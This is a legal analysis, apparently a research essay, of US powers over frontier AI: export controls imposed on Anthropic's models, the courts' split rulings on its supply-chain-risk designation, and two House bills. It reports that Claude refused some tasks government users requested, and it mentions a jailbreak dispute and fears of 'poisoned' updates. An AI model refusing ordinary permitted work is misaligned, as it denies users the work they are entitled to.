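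On its own, this is modest evidence. Only one chamber had passed the bill, legislators sometimes act just to remove doubt, and a House vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. But the bill is consistent with what BIS had been telling companies since 2009, and a judge looking for the best reading would probably find the two together fairly persuasive. If Congress enacts the bill, Commerce would no longer have to treat remote use as a release, though it might still have to show that a model is a controlled item.

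### The dispute over the facts

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it knew of only a narrow technique, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

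Anthropic and the government were partly using different tests, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Anthropic was asking whether Fable added to what an attacker could already do. If it did not, controlling it would hurt American customers and deny adversaries very little. The government could reply that a dangerous ability is enough to justify controls, because nobody can take it back once it has spread and proof of new danger may come too late. Hoefer thinks both positions are serious. The government's test is easier for an agency to apply, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

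Commerce did not publish a standard showing which test it had used. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all frontier developers. In an ordinary case, a court could have made Commerce explain why it restricted Fable but not GPT-5.5.

### An exemption from ordinary rulemaking and review

Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), the act's definitions (§ 551), its procedures for rules and individual decisions (§§ 553–559) and its provisions on judicial review (§§ 701–706) do not apply to these functions, with two exceptions concerning penalties. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* shows that § 4821(a) was still in force in March 2026.

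Commerce therefore did not need good cause to skip notice and comment. Section 558, which normally gives license holders a written warning and a chance to comply, does not apply either. Section 706 is also excluded, so a company cannot ask for arbitrary-and-capricious review in the usual way. ACUS called the department's licensing decisions "final and unreviewable" when describing a similar exemption in an earlier export statute.

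This changes the analysis of Commerce's power as well as its procedure. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court based its rule about the best reading of a statute on § 706. A judge might still interpret the export statute independently, since courts did so long before 1946, but the main textual reason for requiring judges to do so would be missing. The notice-and-comment period in § 4817 still applies because it does not come from § 553, though it is less clear who could enforce it.

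Courts can still usually hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution, and sometimes a claim that they acted entirely outside their statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described the second kind of claim as very narrow and rarely successful. A developer could also ignore the letter and defend itself in a penalty case, but few companies would take that risk. As a result, an interpretation that would lose under *Loper Bright* merely because a better one exists might survive.

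The exemption is defensible because Commerce may need to stop a shipment before it leaves, using intelligence it cannot publish. But Congress presumably had exports in mind when it accepted so little review. If "export" includes any foreigner's use of an American website, the exemption could protect what is in effect a domestic licensing system.

### The Legion LegalTech suit and the end of the order

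Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23. The company used Fable and employed developers in Canada. It called the harm to its business "existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

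Legion alleged that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency economic powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government would surely have used § 4821 against the Administrative Procedure Act claim. The emergency powers claim depended partly on a rule that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from emergency controls. Section 4817(b)(4) also forbids Commerce to use § 4817 to control technology covered by that rule. Legion's argument was therefore stronger than the Harvard essay suggests, because the essay describes the rule as a limit that the export regulations lack. Whether a model counts as informational material is untested.

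On June 26, before the court could rule, Lutnick eased the order. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to listed organizations, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable.

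Commerce withdrew the rest of the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. DW reported that the company had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Legion then dropped its case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

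Anthropic's promises closely resemble license conditions. Commerce got them without issuing a license, explaining why each one was necessary, or defending its reading of the regulations. Courts rarely review such terms, because a company that has just recovered its product has little reason to sue over them.

The withdrawal left open whether using a model is an export. Mayer Brown had suggested a narrower approach, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary control on models with those features. Publication would at least let other developers see whether the control covered them. BIS's authority to apply such a control to remote use would still be disputed.

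### The executive order and the voluntary framework

The June 2 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, ten days before Commerce sent its letter. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump had also shortened a planned review of frontier models from 90 days to 30 after industry leaders warned that it would slow American companies. The institute argues that Commerce then imposed the preclearance system that the order had ruled out, with even less process.

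The two are legally compatible because the order did not change agencies' existing powers. But developers who had taken the disclaimer as a promise had good reason to be surprised.

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, the administration cleared a broad release, according to a news report cited by the Center for American Progress.

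The center sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. It fears that officials could use secret terms to favor political allies, such as by giving one party's national committee early access to a model and denying it to the other's. Londoño, writing from a libertarian perspective, also expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse testing.

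Developers also have reasons of their own to cooperate. A month before the executive order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, proposed voluntary testing two or three weeks before a release. They argued that companies would accept it to avoid blame for a cyberattack and to make mandatory rules less likely. OpenAI's decision is therefore weak evidence of coercion by itself, though the timing and Altman's complaint strengthen it. The government's unpublished framework for voluntary testing might show what happens to a company that refuses.

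### When a request becomes reviewable

A court will normally review a government request only if refusing it has legal consequences, whether or not the government calls it an order. In *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016), a company wanted to mine peat on land that the Corps said contained protected waters. The finding did not require the company to do anything, but it settled the government's position for five years, and the company risked heavy penalties if it went ahead. The Supreme Court held that the company could sue at once.

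Suppose an agency writes to a developer that it will treat a model as unlawful if the developer releases it before the government finishes testing. That looks like *Hawkes*, because the agency has taken a definite position and the developer would ignore it at its own risk. A phone call asking for two more weeks is much less likely to qualify as final agency action. A polite request from an official who has just shut down a competitor's product is harder to classify, because the developer may feel it has no choice, yet the agency can say it has decided nothing.

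Whether a court can review a request also depends on who makes it and what they threaten. The Administrative Procedure Act does not treat the president as an agency, so a request from the president personally would fall outside it. If the threat is another export-control letter, the government could argue that § 4821 blocks review of the threat as well as the letter. Export controls are therefore an especially useful threat for officials who want to avoid court review.

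The First Amendment also limits informal government pressure on speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court found that it had created a system of informal censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it in order to suppress speech. Important factors included the official's power over the company, what she said and whether a reasonable listener would have heard a threat.

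This argument would work best if officials wanted to change a model's political answers. It is less certain to succeed against a delay imposed over hacking risks, because courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as the developer's speech. Because the argument rests on the Constitution, § 4821 would be a much weaker defense against it.

A customer would have a harder time challenging the request than the developer would. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to sue officials for allegedly pressing platforms to remove posts, partly because the platforms had often made their own decisions. Legion could point to a letter that required Anthropic to have a license, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had to prove that OpenAI would have released it sooner without the government's request. Altman's statement would have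 helped prove that, but the customer would still have needed evidence of a threat.

### The Defense Production Act

Before 2026, the Defense Production Act was the statute most often discussed as a basis for federal AI oversight. It is a Korean War law meant to secure supplies for national defense, and Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer it. In October 2023, President Biden used the act to order developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests.

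The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found this use unusual because Commerce had mostly used § 705 for one-time industry surveys, including one on AI in 1994, and the new duty had no end date. The institute still thought the main legal objections were weak. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

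A duty to report is much easier to defend than a licensing requirement because the developer can proceed whatever the report contains. Ball and Frazier doubt that the Defense Production Act allows even compulsory testing. They read § 705 as a supporting power for examining companies' records and finding weak points in supply chains, which is very different from forcing a developer to hand over a model.

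Title I of the act seems more promising because it lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The institute suggests that the government could in theory reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its safety requirements, which would amount to a license to train large models. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and even during the pandemic the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators. A court would probably see rationing chips to slow AI development as a surprising new use of an old statute, and so require clear authorization for it. Congress's 2019 renewal of the act ran only until September 2025, so any later use depends on an extension.

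### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions involving foreign property during a declared emergency. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court held that this does not include a power to tax. A ban on serving certain foreign customers is closer to the act's traditional use. The Treasury already uses the act to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so the department would not have to argue over whether remote use is a "release".

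The act is less useful as a general licensing power. It requires an unusual threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and most of its powers depend on a foreign interest in the property or transaction. An American company releasing a model to American users may involve neither. Developers could also invoke the act's protection for informational materials. The Harvard essay finds a 2019 emergency order on foreign technology a poor basis for licensing because the order addressed risky imports.

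Ball and Frazier think courts would reject both this act and the Communications Act of 1934 as grounds for mandatory testing. They seem right about a rule covering every release. A narrow ban on giving named foreign military bodies access to a model would have a much better chance of being upheld, especially with the three justices who think the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

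### The Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Institute for Law & AI lists the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising existing authorities. One advantage is that they apply to domestic sales and do not require a foreign customer or an emergency.

Deception is the simpler theory. If a developer promises to test every model for dangerous abilities and then releases one without testing it, the FTC can argue that the developer misled customers. But a developer can avoid such a claim by promising less.

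The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), the Third Circuit let the FTC use this standard against a hotel company after hackers repeatedly stole guests' payment details, even though the FTC had no specific rule on data security for hotels. The FTC could make a similar case against a developer whose poor safeguards let criminals steal from consumers. A case based on the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened would be harder to prove, because the FTC would have to show that the injury was likely.

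The FTC also has trouble turning a general duty into an order. After a file with information on about 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network, the agency ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data-security program. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) because it did not prohibit any specific act and left a court to decide later what was reasonable. An FTC order to take "reasonable measures" against AI risks would face the same objection, so the agency would have to name the tests or access controls it wanted.

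The FTC is still not a licensing agency, because section 5 of the FTC Act does not require anyone to get permission before selling a product. The FTC can sue a developer over a practice and can often negotiate a settlement that requires years of outside assessments, which may look much like license conditions. But if it made a rule requiring its approval for every frontier release, it would be claiming a power over new technology that it has not had in more than a century of enforcing the act.

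## Two rulings on whether an AI developer was a supply-chain risk

No court reviewed the export-control order against Anthropic, but two reviewed an earlier action against the company. In March 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes that define the phrase differently. On August 27 a federal district court in California held that Anthropic did not fit the first definition. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that the department could exclude the company under the second. Both statutes cover government purchasing, so neither court interpreted a licensing law, but the rulings show how judges react when officials apply a general phrase about risk to a frontier AI developer.

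### The dispute over two contract terms

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The contract terms for the department allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. In the fall of 2025, the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

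On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

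The formal designations are dated March 3. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which protects the military's national security systems, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the government's information technology. Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under § 4713, so Anthropic filed two cases.

### The California ruling on "adversary" and "sabotage"

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as a danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or degrade it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He reasoned that Anthropic met this definition because its restrictive terms would give it an "operational veto" over the military.

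The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The law's history supported this reading. A Senate committee had worried about suppliers introducing counterfeit parts or malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, traces the statute to a foreign intelligence service's use of a USB drive to infect classified networks, and calls its wording "espionage verbs".

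The government also argued that Anthropic's hostility made sabotage more likely. But Anthropic had shown, and the government did not dispute, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems, and that the department and its contractors tested each new model before use. The government first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and relied on the danger of a "poisoned" update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to the court, only the department's distrust still set Anthropic apart.

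The court refused to accept distrust of a vendor as enough to designate it a supply-chain risk. If a vendor became a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on a contract term, the Secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult, and the statute's limits would be meaningless. Section 3252 allows a designation only when it is "necessary to protect national security". The government's reading would also have let the department avoid the ordinary rules for suspending contractors. Like the Benzene plurality in its reasoning about OSHA, the court rejected a reading partly because it left the agency with almost no limits.

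The department asked for the most deferential kind of review, because predicting supply-chain risks is part of its expertise. The court found nothing in the record that gave an articulable reason to expect sabotage. Even maximum deference would not have helped the department, so the court did not need to decide how much it deserved.

### The missing finding on less intrusive measures

Before designating a company under § 3252, the Secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth repeated the statute's words, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to the committees contained any discussion of alternatives. The court found he had not made a reasoned determination. One obvious alternative was to stop buying from Anthropic under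 normal contracting powers, and the company had offered to help with the transition.

The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it. The government said his office had taken over this work in a reorganization, but it had not amended the regulation.

The court did not treat these errors as harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information. It also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, largely because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

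### The contractor ban and § 558(b)

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic appeared only in a social media post. The government argued that he could not have meant it literally, because he had no authority to issue such a broad order. The court held that the post was final agency action because the head of the department had stated a definite position, effective immediately, and the department could enforce it quietly by not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it. Anthropic won that claim because the government conceded that no statute supported the ban.

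The president's order to stop using Claude led to a ruling under 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), which forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". Eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products. The agencies called this "internal IT housekeeping", but the court found that they were carrying out a punishment and that each decision had immediate consequences for Anthropic, which lost the agency as a customer.

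The court held that the orders were not "authorized by law" because they violated the Constitution. It did not examine what each agency's purchasing statutes permitted. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no notice or chance to respond beforehand, in breach of the Fifth. A company that could not prove a constitutional violation would therefore have to show some other reason why the law did not authorize the sanction.

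Anthropic lost its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers. Under Supreme Court precedent, a claim that the president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim, and Anthropic had not shown that he lacked any constitutional authority of his own to issue the order. Anthropic also lost the § 558(b) claim against five agencies, including Commerce and NASA, that had taken steps against its products but had not clearly made a final decision. The court entered judgment for several other agencies that had taken no action.

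### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Section 4713 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier after making much the same written findings, including one on less intrusive measures. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency head can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. He gave three main reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to block actions it doesn't want the model to take. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested. And a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure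 that the model would work as needed.

None of these reasons requires Anthropic to have acted secretly or meant to harm the military. The definition in § 4713 covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority evidently thought a developer could do this through openly declared safety restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the legislative history points to different threats. If he is right about the court's method, the majority interpreted the words itself, as *Loper Bright* would require, and deferred, if at all, only to the department's assessment of the danger.

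The majority gave that assessment considerable weight, reasoning that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The panel had taken a similar view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

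The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then letting the company contest them. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department reaffirmed its decision on June 3. Anthropic challenged the reaffirmation too.

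On the First Amendment, Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. He relied on the order of events in his opinion, which is excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a share of a $200 million contract in 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. The department acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term.

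Judge Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. At the argument in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

### Why the courts disagreed

The two definitions share much of their wording, but § 4713 is broader at several points.

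| Part of the definition | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| The effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
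| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information-technology products and the information on them |

The California court explained at length why a stubborn vendor is not an adversary, but under § 4713 the government did not have to show that the vendor was one. "Subvert" also implies undermining something, while "manipulate" can simply mean to control or adjust. In that sense, a developer manipulates how a model works whenever it trains the model to refuse a request.

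But the D.C. Circuit could have read the wording more narrowly. Both lists begin with sabotage and malicious acts, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Read that way, "otherwise manipulate" would mean underhanded interference. The broader sense also covers too much, because every software company decides what its product will and won't do. If that alone creates a supply chain risk, the real limits on the Secretary are the findings that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. A court that defers heavily on those findings leaves him few limits.

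The evidence explains less of the disagreement. Both courts considered the same negotiations, and in both cases the department relied heavily on an under secretary's memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports this reliance in the D.C. Circuit case. But the courts drew different conclusions from similar incidents. The California court found that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit saw refusals of government requests as a reason to doubt the product. The California court described the overseas incident as one executive's question to a vendor, after which Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit thought the incident had left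 the department uncertain.

The First Amendment rulings are the best evidence that the courts' approach mattered, because the definitions of supply chain risk do not affect them. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". The California court treated these words as evidence of his motive. Katsas wrote that such rhetoric seldom helps a court judge whether executive action is lawful, and read the post as mainly about the contract. The legal tests also differed somewhat. In California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

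The broader wording of § 4713 made a ruling for the government possible, but the majority probably ruled that way because it was willing to trust the department. Henderson applied the same statute and reached the opposite result.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. It also cites the conflict with the California decision. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a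 risk.

The court had not announced a decision on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but this request is stronger than most because the panel was divided and a decision on a closely related statute conflicts with its ruling.

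The government had also appealed an injunction that the California court issued in March. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit left the § 4713 exclusion in place, so for now the California win does not return Anthropic to the department's supply chain. The California judgment matters more for the company's business with other agencies and with contractors' commercial operations.

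### From purchasing to licensing

A customer can refuse a product for reasons that would not justify banning it. The California court accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. If the military doubts that a model will follow orders in combat, it can reasonably buy another one. The developer can still sell to everyone else, whereas a developer denied a license may have no lawful market. The D.C. Circuit's decision is therefore weak support for an agency that wants to keep a model from the public because it is unsure how the model will behave.

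The California ruling applies somewhat better to AI licensing. The court held that the government had used its power as a sovereign, not merely as a customer, so it did not apply the more lenient First Amendment test for decisions about contractors. The ban on private companies' dealings with Anthropic looked especially like regulation. If an AI agency announced online that nobody could use an unlicensed model, a developer could cite this ruling to show that even an informal post can be final agency action.

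An agency would probably cite the D.C. Circuit to argue for deference on national security. The argument would be strongest if the licensing statute made national security a ground for refusal and the agency relied on intelligence that a judge could not easily assess. It would be weaker for a civilian agency reviewing a consumer chatbot, because the D.C. Circuit was dealing with the military's own systems and had stressed in April that a conflict was under way. A developer could also use the California court's response, since deference cannot supply a reason that is missing from the record.

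The two rulings give mixed guidance on required findings. Suppose a licensing law required an agency to consider less intrusive conditions before refusing a license. The California decision suggests that the agency would need to do more than repeat the statute's words in its refusal. But the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion under a statute that requires a nearly identical finding. A careful agency would explain why measures such as monitoring or limited access could not control the risk.

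Section 558(b) applies well beyond purchasing. If an agency punished a developer for staying out of a voluntary testing program that no statute required it to join, the developer could argue that the agency had imposed a sanction without legal authority. It would not necessarily need to prove retaliation for speech. However, the developer could not use § 558(b) against an export-control order, because Congress has exempted export controls from that section.

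The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also conflict with safety licensing. A license might require a developer to train its models to refuse certain dangerous requests, but the court counted such restrictions as support for calling Claude a supply chain risk. A developer could therefore lose military contracts because of safeguards its license required. Congress could avoid this by allowing separate model versions for government users, or by stating that a safeguard required by a license is not, by itself, a supply chain risk.

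## How the wording of a licensing law moves the limit

The government won only one of the two supply-chain cases, under the more broadly worded statute. Congress now has to decide how broadly to word laws on frontier AI, and two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026 take very different approaches. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines most of its own terms and would give the Commerce Department several limited powers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider every year which companies and systems the law covers. Neither bill would require a license to release a model, but both would let an official take one off the market.

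### What each bill would delegate

The FRONTIER Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor each year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a third-party evaluator licensed by Commerce. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, expects the bill to affect only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

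The AI Kill Switch Act would initially apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development would cost more than $100 million in cloud computing. These companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days and be able to shut those systems down.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety wording | "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | "maintain a technical capability" to stop, suspend or shut down a system |
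| Who defines the terms | Mostly Congress; Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and criteria for significant modifications | Congress sets starting definitions; Homeland Security updates two of them each year |
| Power to license or block a model | No model license; the commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | No model license; Homeland Security may order a shutdown or a lesser step after a "covered incident" |
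| Rulemaking power | Separate powers over listed subjects, using notice and comment | Yearly rules on who is covered and on shutdown capability |
| Court review of orders | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had negotiated for months. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos led Trahan to support it.

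As of September 9, the House had taken no action on the bill since referring it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another cosponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu called on Congress to pass the shutdown bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But in mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Both bills will expire in early January 2027 unless they become law first, though their sponsors could reintroduce the same wording.

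### A safety standard that nobody has to meet

The most open-ended phrase in the FRONTIER Act is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of each. An agency applying this test might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, a comparison that could support almost any conclusion.

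However, the bill makes the acceptable level a benchmark for licensed evaluators and never orders developers to reach it. The evaluators report at least every six months, recommend corrective actions and give an opinion on whether the developer's response is good enough. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing an evaluator access or failing to respond, but the bill does not list rejecting a recommendation as a violation.

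Commerce might try to make the benchmark a duty. The bill requires it to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and elsewhere mostly uses the term for things developers do. Commerce could argue that it may therefore require developers to carry out evaluators' recommendations. A court would probably disagree, because the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing evaluators, and Congress provided no penalty. But the argument is credible, and Congress could settle the question either way by adding "by the developer" or "by the evaluator".

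Commerce has more discretion over the safety frameworks. Its rules on them must cover nine listed subjects "at a minimum", including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the decision to release a model, so it could presumably add others. But the fines are for violating section 4, which sets out what a framework must contain and does not mention these rules. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rules as binding on frameworks. A court would probably accept that, since the rules would otherwise have very little effect, but a cross-reference in section 4 would remove the doubt.

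The same summary reasonably calls Commerce's rulemaking authority "narrow". The bill's only general rulemaking clause like the one in *Lesko* covers the licensing of evaluators, so Commerce could not easily use it to fill gaps in the rest of the law.

The bill also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without registering. Because the Administrative Procedure Act counts a registration as a license, this would arguably be the first federal license for frontier AI. The license would be weak. To register, a developer must file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts and pay a fee, and Commerce gets no express power to reject a complete statement. An official who refused to register a developer until it improved its safety testing would almost certainly lose in court.

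*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, concludes that the government could still learn about much more than it could act on. It points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report to Commerce involve no harm, and that the reporting deadline is now 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft.

### How imminent is an imminent risk?

The commerce secretary's emergency power may be wider than that conclusion suggests. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk fairly narrowly. A model must present a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must happen in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. But the bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as "a present or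 impending catastrophic risk".

A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon carries a foreseeable risk as soon as it is ready. The secretary could argue that the risk is therefore "present", even if nobody is planning an attack. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, and that Congress designed orders lasting 45 or 90 days for emergencies. The developer probably has the better argument, but courts normally follow a statute's own definitions, so the secretary would have a real chance of winning.

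The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would usually get a chance to fix the problem first, and could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. But no court could review the order until the secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the emergency power or the secretary's authority was itself unconstitutional. A developer that suspected retaliation for its public statements would probably have to wait for the final order. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June export-control order against Anthropic did, could end without a judge ever considering it.

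A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. The district court may set the order aside if it is arbitrary or "not in accordance with law". The second ground presumably lets a judge decide independently what "imminent" means.

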